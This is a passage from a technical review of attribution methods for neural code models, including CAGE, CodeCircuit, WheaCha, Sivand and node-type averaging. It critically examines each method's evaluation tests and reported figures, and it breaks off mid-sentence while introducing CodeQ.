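Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with five underlying attribution methods, mostly scoring whole sentences instead of tokens. Their datasets contain no code. In arithmetic word problems padded with irrelevant sentences, they measured the share of necessary sentences that received roughly equal credit. CAGE raised this share in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. The improvement depended heavily on the underlying method. For Qwen 3 4B, CAGE raised the share from 0.19 to 0.44 when the scores came from replacing sentences, but only from 0.38 to 0.41 when they came from integrated gradients. CAGE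 also did better in all 120 comparisons in which they removed high-scoring sentences from prompts about arithmetic, lists of facts and multi-step questions, though sometimes by as little as 0.001.

The scaling has drawbacks that could matter more for programs. Each generated token passes exactly one unit of credit back to the prompt, even a colon that Python's grammar requires, so in an explanation of a whole function that colon counts as much as the `0`. CAGE also drops evidence that an instruction worked against the output. If a prompt forbids loops and the model writes `for` anyway, the instruction may have a negative score, which CAGE sets to zero.

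Walker and Ewetz defend both restrictions on the grounds that scores can otherwise grow without limit or cancel out. They report that relaxing either one consistently made the results worse, but in one of their tests on Qwen 3 8B, skipping the scaling slightly improved them. The amount of computation is another obstacle for code. With integrated gradients at the 20 steps they used, a 200-token function needs 4,000 forward and backward passes.

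### Graphs inside the model

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also uses "attribution graphs", but its graphs describe the model's internal computation. It replaces parts of each layer with a transcoder, a network trained to imitate the layer's output using a small number of active features. Most nodes in the graph are these features, and the edges show how much one feature contributes to another. Extra nodes represent whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. CodeCircuit uses the graphs to predict whether a line of generated code is correct, rather than to trace the code back to the prompt as CAGE does.

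He and colleagues built one graph per line of code written by Gemma 2 2B, for short programming tasks in Python, Java and C++. They summarized each graph by properties such as its number of active features, its density and the influence of its error nodes, then trained a classifier on these summaries to detect incorrect lines. The results are given as AUROC, the percentage chance that the classifier rates a random incorrect line as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing gives 50%.

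| Language tested | Best comparison method | CodeCircuit, same language in training | CodeCircuit, best other language in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 51.4 | 79.9 | 55.4 |
| Java | 57.5 | 68.1 | 62.2 |
| C++ | 59.1 | 72.2 | 59.3 |

The comparison methods use the model's confidence or changes in its hidden states. CodeCircuit clearly does better than they do when trained and tested on the same language, but it loses most of that advantage when tested on a different one. He and colleagues still describe the patterns as universal, because the transferred classifiers beat the method that uses the top token's probability. For C++, the best transferred classifier is only 0.3 points ahead of the best comparison method.

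A more serious problem is that the labels partly depend on a line's position. GPT-4o judged the lines and was told to mark every line after the first violation of the task as incorrect too, so later lines are more likely to be labeled incorrect, whatever they contain. Later lines also have more preceding text, and a graph over more text tends to have more active features. The classifier may therefore partly be detecting how far into the program a line is. That would also fit the finding that AUROC rose from about 80% to nearly 92% for longer Python programs. Comparing it with a classifier given only the line number would help test this.

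He and colleagues also changed the model's computation directly. In a binary search, the model had written `high = mid`, which can make the loop run forever. When they suppressed one feature, it wrote the correct update, `high = mid - 1`. This is evidence that the feature affected that line, but one example doesn't show how often such a repair succeeds or breaks something else.

### Changing a token and continuing

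*TokenScope* (Esmaeili, 2026) is a tool that records each token's probability, the main alternatives, the model's uncertainty and the attention weights while the model writes code. Users can replace any token and let the model continue from there, and the tool keeps both versions as branches. For Python, it also uses a syntax tree to group the measurements by expression, statement, line or block.

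The paper demonstrates the tool on a sorting function, where replacing `return` with `print` starts a new branch, but it reports no controlled experiment. Its "attention mass" measure is meant to be the average attention that a token receives from later tokens, but the formula divides by the total number of tokens minus one, not by the number of later tokens. This understates the average for tokens later in the sequence. In a 101-token sequence, a token that receives a weight of 0.1 from every later token scores 0.1 if it is first but 0.05 if it is 51st.

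TokenScope needs access to token probabilities and attention weights, which rules out many commercial models. With that access, a user can check an attribution score directly by replacing tokens. For example, they could change `even` in the name `sum_even` to `odd` and leave the prompt alone. If the model then wrote `== 1`, the name would have overridden the prompt. If it still wrote `== 0`, the name might have mattered less than its score suggested.

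## Tests of whether the scores show what the model uses

Nobody knows in advance which parts of a program a model uses, so attribution scores can't be checked against a known answer. In most tests, researchers edit the program and check whether the model's output changes as the scores predict. In others, they change the model or compare the scores with lines that developers know to be faulty.

### Deletion and insertion

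A deletion test removes the highest-scoring parts of a program and measures how far the output drops. An insertion test starts from an empty or masked program and restores the highest-scoring parts first. Good scores should make the output fall quickly in a deletion test and rise quickly in an insertion test. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Fidelity*, use a common form of the deletion test, averaged over $T$ programs:

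$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big[f(x_i) - f(x_i^*)\big]$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the probability that program $i$ is vulnerable, and $x_i^*$ is the same program after a change to its $k$ highest-scoring tokens.

Cheng and colleagues tested ten attribution methods, not including integrated gradients, on seven vulnerability detectors. One detector, SySeVR, is a recurrent network. On SARD, a database of test programs with known weaknesses, changing the seven tokens that LIME scored highest lowered SySeVR's probability by 0.86 on average, compared with 0.13 for seven random tokens. On BigVul, which contains functions from real projects, the drops were 0.22 and 0.01.

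Cheng and colleagues also ran a keep-only test on detectors that read graphs. The test masks everything except the highest-scoring nodes and checks whether the probability stays high. Randomly chosen nodes also did well, because the output on real functions barely changed whatever the researchers masked. A good result is therefore weak evidence that the scores show what the model uses, unless random scores do clearly worse.

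Redundancy causes trouble here as it does for occlusion, so the result depends on how many tokens the tester removes at a time.

### When edited programs no longer look like code

Deleting code may lower a model's output because the remaining input is unlike the training data, rather than because the deleted code carried information the model needed. *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (Suneja, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a vulnerability detector with an F1 of 99%. A short C function writes past the end of an array. Shortening one condition from `b < a` to `b` leaves the bug in place but changes the detector's prediction from buggy to non-buggy, so a deletion test would attribute the bug to `< a`.

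In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining image classifiers as a remedy. Their test, ROAR, replaces the highest-scoring pixels in every training image with a fixed value, trains a new network on the edited images and measures its accuracy on test images edited the same way. The new network has seen such edits, so a loss of accuracy should come from the missing information. However, Wang, Wang and Wang point out in *WheaCha* (2021) that the new network is not the one that produced the scores.

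This matters most when the input is redundant. Suppose a classifier relies on `for` alone, although `%` would serve equally well. If someone removes `for` from all the training programs, a new network can learn to use `%` and be just as accurate. `for` would then appear unimportant in the test, even though the original classifier depended on it.

Developers can avoid the problem by training the original model on the same kind of edits. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of Steerling-8B, the masked-diffusion model that Nguyen also tested. Masked-diffusion models learn to restore text in which any share of the tokens, from none to all, is masked. Madsen and colleagues argue that a mask therefore has a learned meaning, "no information at this position", and is a fair way to remove a token. That makes deletion tests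 more trustworthy for this model, but training hides tokens at random, whereas a deletion test might hide every informative token and leave only punctuation. This approach also doesn't help anyone explaining a model trained in the usual way.

Another remedy is to replace tokens with plausible alternatives. *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (2021) describes a method that masks a few tokens, fills the gaps with a language model, and searches for a natural-looking replacement that changes the prediction. The experiments covered three models that Facebook used on code changes, including one that predicts whether a change will slow a program down. However, the result depends on the replacement, since a changed prediction may be due to what the new tokens add rather than what the old ones contributed.

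Chu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Detection*, search for a similar change in a program's graph. Their tool, CFExplainer, looks for the smallest set of edges whose removal makes a detector classify the code as safe. In their example, a buffer overflow in the video software FFmpeg, a web server can supply a negative chunk size. Removing the one edge that carries this value to the buffer-size calculation changes the classification, which points the developer to the missing check. During the search, however, edges have strengths between 0 and 1, so CFExplainer depends on how the detector responds to partly present edges, much as integrated gradients depends on how a model responds to partly present tokens.

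### Randomizing the weights

Another check changes the model instead of the program. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the explanations. Scores that stay the same after this can't reflect anything the network learned. Some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, failed the test. Their explanations mostly traced the outlines of objects, which are in the image regardless of what the network learned.

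A program that colours every loop and operator red would fail for the same reason, though its output might look convincing on `reverse_digits`. Integrated gradients is also partly at risk, because randomizing the layers above the embeddings doesn't change one factor in each score, the distance between the token's embedding and the baseline input. A token far from the baseline may keep a high score, especially if the user combines the scores for its embedding dimensions with an L2 norm, which discards their signs. Passing the check is weak evidence, since scores from a badly approximated integral also change when the weights do.

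### Reducing a program

Program reduction removes as much of a program as possible while the prediction stays the same, and treats what remains as the model's evidence, without using scores. *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models Through Program Simplification* (Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour, 2021) presents Sivand, a tool built on delta debugging, which engineers use to shrink a file that crashes a program. Sivand splits the input into pieces and tests each piece alone, then the input without each piece. Whenever the prediction stays the same, it continues with the smaller program. If every test changes the prediction, it splits the input into finer pieces. It stops when removing any single token would change the prediction.

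In one example, code2vec correctly names an Android method `onCreate`. Sivand, working character by character, reduces the method to this:

```java
d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}
```

The probability is still 0.79 after every sign of Android is removed. A call to another method with the same name is enough to produce the prediction.

| Model | Task | Average share of tokens removed | Overlap with attention |
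|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | Naming methods | 62% | 64% |
| code2seq | Naming methods | 61% | 73% |
| Recurrent network | Variable misuse | 94% | – |
| Transformer | Variable misuse | 89% | 86% |

For variable misuse, the percentages exclude the variables, which Sivand can't remove in this task. If k tokens remain after reduction, the overlap is the share of them that are also among the k tokens with the highest attention weights. Sivand could reduce inputs by about the same amount without changing the prediction, whether the prediction was wrong (65% on average) or correct (63%). Rabin and colleagues conclude that the models rely on a few simple patterns and largely ignore the rest of the function.

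The reduced programs are an extreme case of input unlike the training data. *Syntax-Guided Program Reduction for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models* (Rabin, Hussain and Alipour, 2022) reports that only about 10% of the versions delta debugging generates are valid code. The paper's improved tool removes whole branches of the syntax tree, so every version parses, and it removed 20% more tokens on average in half the time. However, a one-line remnant with valid syntax still doesn't resemble a real method, and code that is enough to produce a prediction may not be the code the model used.

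### Sufficient and necessary parts

WheaCha addresses the second problem with a stricter definition. Wang and colleagues divide a program $P$ into wheat, $W$, which is the part that the model $M$ uses, and chaff, which is everything else. The wheat is the smallest part that satisfies both of these conditions:

$$M(W) = M(P), \qquad M(P \setminus W) \neq M(P)$$

The wheat is sufficient because the model gives the same answer from the wheat alone (the equality), and necessary because the model gives a different answer without it (the inequality).

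The main example is a Java method that inserts an item into a list. It gets the list from `retQueue()`, returns early if the position is too large, adds the item, sends a notification and writes "Add item;" to a log. A network called seq-GNN predicts the name `addItem` from the method's body with a probability of 0.743.

| Part | Prediction from this part alone | Prediction without it |
|---|---|---|
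| `log("Add item;")` | `addItem` | `addItem` |
| `mItems.add(position, genItem())` | `addItem` | A different name |
| `mItems.add()` | `addItem` | `retQueue` |

The log message is sufficient for the prediction, so program reduction could return it as the explanation. But removing it from the full method hardly changes seq-GNN's probabilities, so it isn't necessary. The wheat is `mItems.add()`, because the call is still both sufficient and necessary without its arguments.

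Testing every combination of $n$ tokens would take $2^n$ trials, so the researchers' tool tries single statements first, then pairs, and so on, stopping at the smallest number that works. It then trims the fragment by deleting tokens or replacing names with ones the model has never seen. The process takes less than 20 seconds per program on average, because no program needed more than three statements. For every model, about half or more of the final fragments, called wheats, contained only identifiers.

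For the `addItem` prediction, integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline gave its five highest scores to `List` (0.13), `position` (0.081), `log` (0.073), `mItems` (0.042) and `size` (0.009). None of these tokens is in the wheat, although another occurrence of `mItems` is. The name occurs three times in the method, and the high score went to an occurrence outside the `add` call. A user who added up the scores for each name could reach a different conclusion about the same explanation.

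Wang and colleagues then measured how often a method's highest-scoring features included the entire wheat. The table shows the percentage of programs for which the top 10% and top 90% of features included all of it.

| Model | Integrated gradients, 10% / 90% | SHAP, 10% / 90% | Attention, 10% / 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | 8 / 28 | 4 / 55 | 53 / 69 |
| seq-GNN | 2 / 26 | 6 / 61 | 41 / 60 |
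| GGNN | 2 / 23 | 5 / 65 | 38 / 61 |
| CodeBERT | 6 / 30 | 6 / 74 | 42 / 63 |

These figures also give a minimum for how often the methods disagree. For CodeBERT, the top 10% by attention contained the wheat in 42% of programs and the top 10% by integrated gradients in 6%, so the two selections differed in at least 36% of programs. For code2vec the minimum is 44%. The true rates are probably much higher, since this calculation misses any disagreement that doesn't involve the wheat.

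The top 90% of tokens ranked by integrated gradients included the whole wheat only 23% to 30% of the time, while a random 90% would include all of an eight-token wheat about 43% of the time ($0.9^8$). Punctuation may be the reason. On one dataset, 78% of seq-GNN's wheats had at most three statements with one identifier each, but the average wheat had 6.7 tokens, so brackets and semicolons must count as tokens. A method could then rank the decisive identifier first and still fail because it gave a semicolon a low score.

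### Is the wheat a fair standard?

A fragment such as `mItems.add();` is also unlike a typical training program, so Wang and colleagues adapted the retraining test. They generated similar fragments from the training programs and asked 458 students and 84 hired developers whether each one fitted its label. They then retrained the models with these fragments included and searched for the wheat again. The wheat was the same as before for 92.5% to 97.3% of programs, whereas Sivand's reduced programs were the same for only 38% to 46%.

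Comparing explanations before and after retraining improves on ROAR, which uses only the retrained network. But the procedure may favour agreement, because fragments that people approved kept their original label, and retraining therefore rewarded the models for relying on them.

A program can also have more than one wheat. Suppose a classifier recognises digit-reversing programs by any two of `while`, `%` and `/`. Each pair is sufficient, and each is necessary because removing it leaves only one token. The program therefore has three equally small wheats, and the search returns one. Integrated gradients gives each token a score of 1/3, which is reasonable since the tokens are interchangeable. But if the search returns `while` and `%`, the score for `/` looks like a mistake.

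Wang and colleagues checked 79,208 wheats (the smallest sets of code features they found to be both sufficient and necessary for a prediction) over nearly three months of computation. They never found a smaller one, but a prediction could still have other wheats of the same size. Their retraining results show that alternatives exist. In 0.8% to 3.9% of programs, the retrained model's wheat had nothing in common with the original model's wheat. These new wheats had already been sufficient and necessary for the original model, but they were longer than the wheats first found for it.

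The definition also doesn't show how tokens work together. The wheat consists of `for` and `%` whether the classifier needs both tokens or just one, no matter which. If either token is enough, neither is necessary by itself, so the smallest part that meets both conditions is still the pair.

In the published version, presented at OOPSLA in October 2023, Wang and colleagues tested whether explanations help people identify defective models, such as ones trained on mislabelled or biased data. According to the abstract on the SPLASH (2023) conference site, users were far more accurate with WheaCha than with Sivand, counterfactual explanations, integrated gradients or SHAP. This is better evidence than asking people whether they like an explanation, because the researchers knew which models were defective. WheaCha's advantage may come partly from presentation, since a short fragment is easier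 to read than a list of scores.

### Comparing scores with known faulty lines

Vulnerability detection has an external standard that most tasks lack. When developers fix a vulnerability, the lines they change give an indication of where the fault was. The overlap measure that Pintore and colleagues used, which they call detection alignment, relies on these lines. If $r_l$ is the score of line $l$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and $G$ is the set of faulty lines, then

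$$\mathrm{DA} = \frac{\sum_{l \in G} r_l}{|G| + \sum_{l \notin G} r_l}$$

The numerator is the total score of the faulty lines, and the denominator is the number of faulty lines plus the total score of all the other lines. A vulnerable function that the detector misses counts as 0.

The CodeT5 detector with an F1 of 0.93 had an average alignment of only 0.0777 using integrated gradients, but scores on lines other than the faulty ones lower this measure quickly. The table shows how much they lower it for a 20-line function with one faulty line.

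| Score of the faulty line | Score of each other line | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.345 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.149 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.048 |

The first three explanations rank the faulty line first, so a developer who checked lines in order would find the bug immediately. With five faulty lines instead of one, a score of 0.5 on every line would give an alignment of 0.2. An alignment of 0.0777 could therefore be better or worse than chance, depending on the length of the functions and the number of faulty lines, and the published results include no comparison with chance.

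A detector's alignment is also a poor guide to its performance. When Pintore and colleagues trained the same kind of model on the Devign dataset and tested it on BigVul, its F1 was 0.10 and its alignment was 0.1381, well above that of the accurate detector. Only 1,005 of the 18,864 test functions are vulnerable, so flagging every function would also give an F1 of 0.10. Across the detectors tested, those with higher F1 tended to have lower alignment (rank correlation about −0.61), but the sample was too small for this correlation to be statistically significant.

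The detectors read at most 510 tokens of code, but 426 of the 1,055 vulnerable functions used for the measure were longer. A faulty line past that limit never reaches the detector, so no attribution method can highlight it. Such functions could provide direct evidence of shortcuts. If a detector consistently flags functions whose faulty lines are all past the limit, without flagging as many safe functions of the same length, it must be using something other than those lines.

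The recorded lines aren't always the only reasonable answer either. Cheng and colleagues distinguish the lines that trigger a vulnerability from the lines that fix it. In one SARD program, a call to `memmove` reads beyond a buffer of 50 characters, and the fix is to allocate 100 characters several lines earlier. An explanation that highlights `memmove` identifies where the error happens but gets no credit for it if only the changed lines count. Comparing scores with eye-tracking records of where programmers look tests plausibility, or whether an explanation matches human reading habits, and would not show whether the model uses the highlighted code.

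### Wrong lines or wrong scores

Low alignment has two main explanations. The detector may rely on the wrong lines, in which case the scores could be faithful, or it may use the faulty line and the attribution method may fail to show it. Pintore and colleagues favour the first explanation, but alignment alone isn't enough to tell which is correct.

Cheng and colleagues retrained a graph-based detector, Reveal, on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions that differed almost only in the fixing lines. If a detector learns to use those lines, a faithful method should start to highlight them. The table shows what share of the nodes in the fixing lines were among the seven highest-scoring nodes, and the fidelity in a deletion test of those seven nodes. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer search for a set of edges that preserves the prediction, while the other three methods use the network's gradients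 or internal values.

| Method | Coverage, original | Coverage, retrained | Fidelity, original | Fidelity, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| PGExplainer | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| GradCAM | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| GNN-LRP | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.28 |

After the detector was retrained, coverage rose for the three methods that use the network's internals. The methods hadn't changed, so at least some of the earlier mismatch probably came from the detector. But coverage for the retrained detector ranged from 0.50 to 0.80 across methods, so the choice of method matters too.

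Fidelity fell for all five methods, even where coverage improved. Cheng and colleagues conclude that tests based on editing programs are unsuitable for vulnerability detection, because edits to irrelevant code can easily change the detector's verdict. This is a good reason not to use fidelity to measure how well a method finds vulnerabilities, but a weaker objection to using it to measure what the model uses. If a detector relies on a shortcut, a faithful explanation should have high fidelity and low coverage.

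To show how sensitive the detectors are, Cheng and colleagues made random edits, each changing one to three tokens or graph nodes. Of the edits that changed a verdict from vulnerable to safe, between 43% and 90%, depending on the detector, touched neither the triggering nor the fixing lines. But most random edits miss these lines anyway. If the lines contain 15% of a function's tokens, an edit to one token misses them 85% of the time, and an edit to three tokens misses them 61% of the time. To tell whether the detectors are unusually sensitive to irrelevant code, one would have to compare the edits that changed the verdict with those that didn't.

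Their repair test is more convincing, and it needs no attribution scores. They took 100 vulnerable functions that the detectors had correctly flagged in each group of SARD programs and repaired them by hand in ways not found in the training data. In the `memmove` example, they limited the copy to 50 characters instead of enlarging the buffer. The seven detectors recognised only 10% to 32% of the hand-repaired functions as safe, 55 to 87 percentage points lower than with the original fixes. The detectors had apparently learned to recognise the usual fixes rather than what makes the code unsafe.

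Suneja and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using program reduction. They shrank each flagged function, keeping only versions that compiled and that the detector still flagged, and then used the bug checker Infer to see whether the original vulnerability remained. Recall is the share of vulnerable functions that a detector flags. Their stricter measure, signal-aware recall, counts a function only if its smallest flagged version still contains the original vulnerability. For three kinds of network, recall was in the high 90s, but signal-aware recall was around 60%. A detector that can use either the real flaw or a shortcut may also score lower, because reduction may keep only the shortcut, but flagging code that no longer contains the flaw is still a false alarm.

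The detectors in both studies were small networks without a pretrained language model. In 2025, Pintore and colleagues tested detectors that were pretrained on code, but these also transferred badly from one dataset to another. Detectors trained on Devign or PrimeVul had an F1 of at most 0.29 on BigVul, compared with up to 0.93 for those trained on BigVul itself. Poor labels explain part of the gap for Devign, where earlier research found that only 24% of the functions marked as vulnerable were vulnerable.

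## Grouping scores by syntactic node type

A high score for `strcpy` in one function is weak evidence about how a vulnerability detector treats other functions. To look for wider patterns, researchers combine scores from many programs, which requires categories that all the programs share.

### From names to node types

Variable names make poor categories for grouping scores. One student program that Han and colleagues explained stores the reversed number in `num2`, while `reverse_digits` stores it in `r`. In a program for another exercise, `num2` might be the second of two numbers to add. An average score for `num2` would cover few programs and mix variables that have different purposes. But pycparser gives `num2` and `r` the same node type, `ID`, which appears in almost every C program.

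Grouping by node type usually takes five steps:

1. Compute an attribution score for every token or tree node in a program.
2. If the scores belong to tokens, parse the program and match each token to a node.
3. Normalize the scores so that programs with a large change in output don't swamp the rest.
4. Combine the scores of all nodes of the same type within the program.
5. Average the result for each type over the programs.

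One version of the whole calculation, for node type $T$, is

$$S(T) = \frac{1}{|P_T|}\sum_{p \in P_T}\frac{\sum_{v \in p,\ \mathrm{type}(v) = T} a_v}{\sum_{u \in p} |a_u|}$$

where $a_v$ is the score of node $v$ and $P_T$ is the set of programs that contain at least one node of type $T$. Every part of this formula has reasonable alternatives, and they can give different rankings.

### Sums, means and signs

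Suppose an attribution method gives these scores to two short programs, each with one loop, four names and one constant. The scores are invented and add up to 1 in each program.

| Node type | Nodes | Score of each node, program A | Score of each node, program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | 1 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| Identifier | 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Constant | 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

In program A, summing the scores by type ties For and Identifier at 0.40, with Constant next at 0.20. Taking the mean instead keeps For first but moves Identifier to last, at 0.10. The sum measures the identifiers' total contribution, while the mean measures their average contribution. Sums favour common types. If every node had the same score, ranking by sum would order the types by frequency.

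The loop raised the output in program A and lowered it by the same amount in program B. Its signed average is 0, the same as for a loop that the model ignores, while the average of its absolute values is 0.40. With absolute values, however, random errors around zero no longer cancel, so a node type with noisy scores looks important. The result also depends on whether the researcher takes absolute values before or after adding scores together. Two names with scores of +0.3 and −0.3 give a total of 0.6 if absolute values are taken first and 0 otherwise.

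Normalization can also change the result. The absolute scores in program B add up to 1.80, and dividing by this total shrinks its loop's score to −0.22. The signed average of the For scores is then 0.09 instead of 0. Dividing by the signed total would leave both programs unchanged, but it inflates the scores when that total is close to zero, turning 0.51 and −0.50 into 51 and −50. Any normalization also gives a program whose output barely moved the same weight as one whose output rose from 0 to 1.

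A third program might use `while` and contain no For node. Counting its For score as 0 gives the mean contribution of `for` loops across all programs, while leaving it out gives the mean only for programs that contain them. When programs differ in length, the mean also depends on whether scores are averaged within each program first. Suppose one program has 100 names that each score 0.01 and another has two names that each score 0.40. The mean over all 102 names is about 0.02, but the mean of the two programs' means is about 0.2.

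### Matching tokens to the tree

When a tokenizer splits `num2` into `num` and `2`, researchers usually add up the fragments' scores, which keeps the program's total unchanged. Tokens that cross a boundary between syntax nodes are harder to handle. For example, `(int` contains a parenthesis and a type name, so the researcher has to divide its score between two nodes or give it to the smallest node that contains both.

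Some inner nodes, such as pycparser's `Compound` for a block in braces, have no text of their own. A model that reads the tree has an embedding for `Compound`, so the node can receive its own score. In a model that reads tokens, `Compound` can get a score only from the braces or the statements inside them. A score for `While` in a tree model and a score for the token `while` in a language model therefore apply to different inputs.

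Nesting makes the choice more important. The `%` in `reverse_digits` belongs to a `BinaryOp` node, which lies inside another `BinaryOp`, an `Assignment`, a `Compound`, the `While`, another `Compound` and the `FuncDef`. If every node gets the sum of all the scores inside it, the score of `%` is counted seven times and `FuncDef` always gets the total for the whole program. The loop contains 24 of the function's 40 units of text, so `While` would get 60% of the total even if all the units had equal scores. Giving each node only its own tokens avoids this repeated counting, but then the `While` score covers little more than the keyword and its parentheses.

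Pycparser also needs valid code and stops at a syntax error. Tree-sitter is more useful for unfinished code because it still returns a tree, with an error node marking the part it could not parse. Averaging scores by node type over such programs then includes an "error" type, whose score depends on how much code the parser failed to recognise.

### Eight models on three tasks

Han and colleagues combine explanations of single predictions with averages by node type. They rebuilt eight models in one software framework and trained each to classify code by function, detect clones and search code. For clone detection, they used BigCloneBench, which contains Java methods, and OJClone, which pairs C programs from 15 of the POJ-104 exercises. They counted a search as successful if the model ranked the right program among the top 10 of 999 candidates.

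| Model | Classification accuracy | Clone F1, BigCloneBench | Clone F1, OJClone | Successful searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 94.31% | 0.872 | 0.857 | 60.27% |
| Transformer | 90.74% | 0.940 | 0.410 | 53.99% |
| TBCNN | 94.00% | 0.920 | 0.496 | 0.75% |
| AutoenCODE | 80.83% | 0.256 | 0.274 | 1.32% |
| code2vec | 91.32% | 0.870 | 0.668 | 39.48% |
| code2seq | 84.85% | 0.896 | 0.249 | 72.73% |
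| GGNN | 96.06% | 0.906 | 0.880 | 44.37% |
| ASTNN | 98.09% | 0.939 | 0.935 | 40.72% |

No tree model beats both token models on every task. ASTNN and GGNN, which use information about the order of statements or the flow of data, do best at classification. Code2seq, which splits names into words that may also occur in the query, clearly does best at code search. Plain text is also useful for code search, since the average cosine similarity between a program's word embeddings and its own query is 0.784, compared with 0.677 for an unrelated query.

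Ranking the 999 candidates at random would succeed 1.0% of the time, so TBCNN and AutoenCODE learned almost nothing useful for code search. Their attribution scores on this task explain an output nearly unrelated to whether the program matches the query.

Han and colleagues then applied integrated gradients, with all-zero embeddings as the baseline input. They ranked the tokens of each example program by score and coloured the top 60%, with red for the highest third of these, orange for the middle third and yellow for the lowest. The colours show only rank, so a program in which every score is close to zero has the same share of coloured tokens as one with a few very large scores.

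Han and colleagues' main example for classification is a program that reverses the digits of an integer with a `for` loop. LSTM, TBCNN, GGNN and ASTNN classified it correctly, and the other four models did not. Three of the four successful models gave high scores to the loop's header, while three of the four unsuccessful ones gave it scores near zero. GGNN and ASTNN also gave high scores to the loop's body, which does the reversing, but so did AutoenCODE, which misclassified the program. The researchers conclude that a model must capture both the control statements and the statements that carry out the task.

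Eight models are too few for this pattern to mean much. If the four models that highlighted the loop header had been picked at random from the eight, at least three of them would have been successful 24% of the time. Two of the three models that highlighted the loop body were successful, and a random pick of three would include at least two successful models half the time.

The examples are also unusual. The eight models' error rates add up to 0.70, so on average, fewer than one of them misclassifies a given test program. Four models misclassified the main example, and five misclassified one of the two further digit-reversing programs in the appendix. The other appendix program has no loop, only divisions and a chain of `if` statements, and every model except AutoenCODE classified it correctly, so recognising this class evidently doesn't require a loop.

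For clone detection, the main example is a pair of Java methods that copy data from an input to an output in different ways. Only AutoenCODE failed to recognise the pair, and it gave no credit to the line that creates the output stream. Han and colleagues point out that every other model highlighted at least one token related to the streams. But 60% of the tokens were highlighted, so if five tokens were relevant, random scores would highlight at least one of them about 99% of the time.

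In the code search example, the query asks for the number of characters that match at the start of two strings. The four models that found the right method (LSTM, Transformer, code2seq and ASTNN) highlighted words such as `match`, `String`, `length` and `char`, while the other four missed `length`. Most of TBCNN's attribution was on inner nodes, so few words in its program are coloured.

### Do the averages agree with the examples?

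Han and colleagues acknowledge that findings about individual programs may not hold in general, so they averaged normalized scores by node type for the six tree models. They plotted the averages as grids, with darker cells for higher scores. They left out LSTM and Transformer because these don't process syntax trees, although a parser could have supplied the node types. They sorted the common types into three groups: initialization (such as `FuncDef` and `Assignment`), control statements (such as `Return` and `Break`) and expressions.

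| Task | Groups expected to matter | Pattern reported |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Control, expressions | GGNN and ASTNN high on both; TBCNN, code2vec and code2seq high on one; AutoenCODE lowest |
| Clone detection | Initialization, expressions | All models high except AutoenCODE |
| Code search | Initialization, expressions | code2seq highest; code2vec, ASTNN and GGNN lower |

They conclude that the average scores largely agree with the scores for individual programs and with the models' performance, but the evidence for this is thin. If the conclusion were right, a few well-chosen examples would be a fair guide to the model.

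The classification averages cover only category 56, the digit-reversing programs, which is one of 104 classes and about 1% of POJ-104. The example programs come from the same class. Agreement between the averages and the examples could therefore show that the examples are typical of that class, but not that the models treat the other 103 classes the same way. The accuracies in the comparison, however, cover all 104 classes.

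Han and colleagues also judged the agreement by eye, which makes it easy to choose groups that fit the result. They describe TBCNN, code2vec and code2seq as moderate performers in classification, and GGNN and ASTNN as the best. But TBCNN is only 2 percentage points behind GGNN and 9 points ahead of code2seq. In clone detection, the five models other than AutoenCODE have F1 scores between 0.870 and 0.939, so the agreement is only that the one poor model has pale cells. A numerical test would compare the share of each model's score that falls on the chosen node types with the model's accuracy. With six models, the rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level.

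Part of the agreement could also come from how the scores are calculated. They divide the change in a model's output among its inputs, so a model whose output changes less has lower scores overall. If a single colour scale covers all six models, that model will look pale everywhere, whichever node types it uses. Normalizing within each program would prevent this, but Han and colleagues don't explain how they normalized the scores.

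### A sum that may always be zero

A more basic problem affects the classification results. A classifier with 104 classes has 104 outputs, and attribution needs one number. Han and colleagues write that they added up the differences between corresponding values in the output vectors for the program and the baseline input. They also write that the classifier ends in a softmax, so these values are probabilities, and their sum is 1 for every input:

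$$F(x) = \sum_{c=1}^{104} p_c(x) = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = 0 \ \text{ for every } i$$

The total to divide is therefore 1 − 1 = 0, and every score is also 0 because a constant has no gradient. The published pictures are full of colour, but colouring scores by rank would produce that even from tiny rounding errors.

The program more likely used the logits instead of the probabilities. Han and colleagues built the models in PyTorch, whose standard cross-entropy loss applies the softmax itself, so PyTorch classifiers often return logits. Using logits would give nonzero scores, but the sum of all the logits is a poor measure of what the model predicts.

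| Effect of a token on the logits | Change in the sum | Change in the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Raises "reverses digits" by 3, lowers "tests for palindromes" by 3 | 0 | Large |
| Raises all 104 logits by 0.1 | 10.4 | None |

The token in the first row may determine the classification and still receive zero attribution. Alternatively, the sum may have used absolute differences, which would measure how far the output moved from the baseline output but not towards which class. Using the probability or logit of one class, as is usual, avoids the problem.

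The classification scores don't explain why a model predicted "reverses digits" rather than another class, and averaging them by node type can't fix that. Clone detection and code search don't have this problem because each has a single output.

### Counting rationales with CodeQ

CodeQ, by Khati and colleagues, groups explanations of generated code. They presented the current version at the software engineering conference ICSE in April 2026. CodeQ explains each predicted token with a rationale, a set of earlier tokens that it builds up one at a time:

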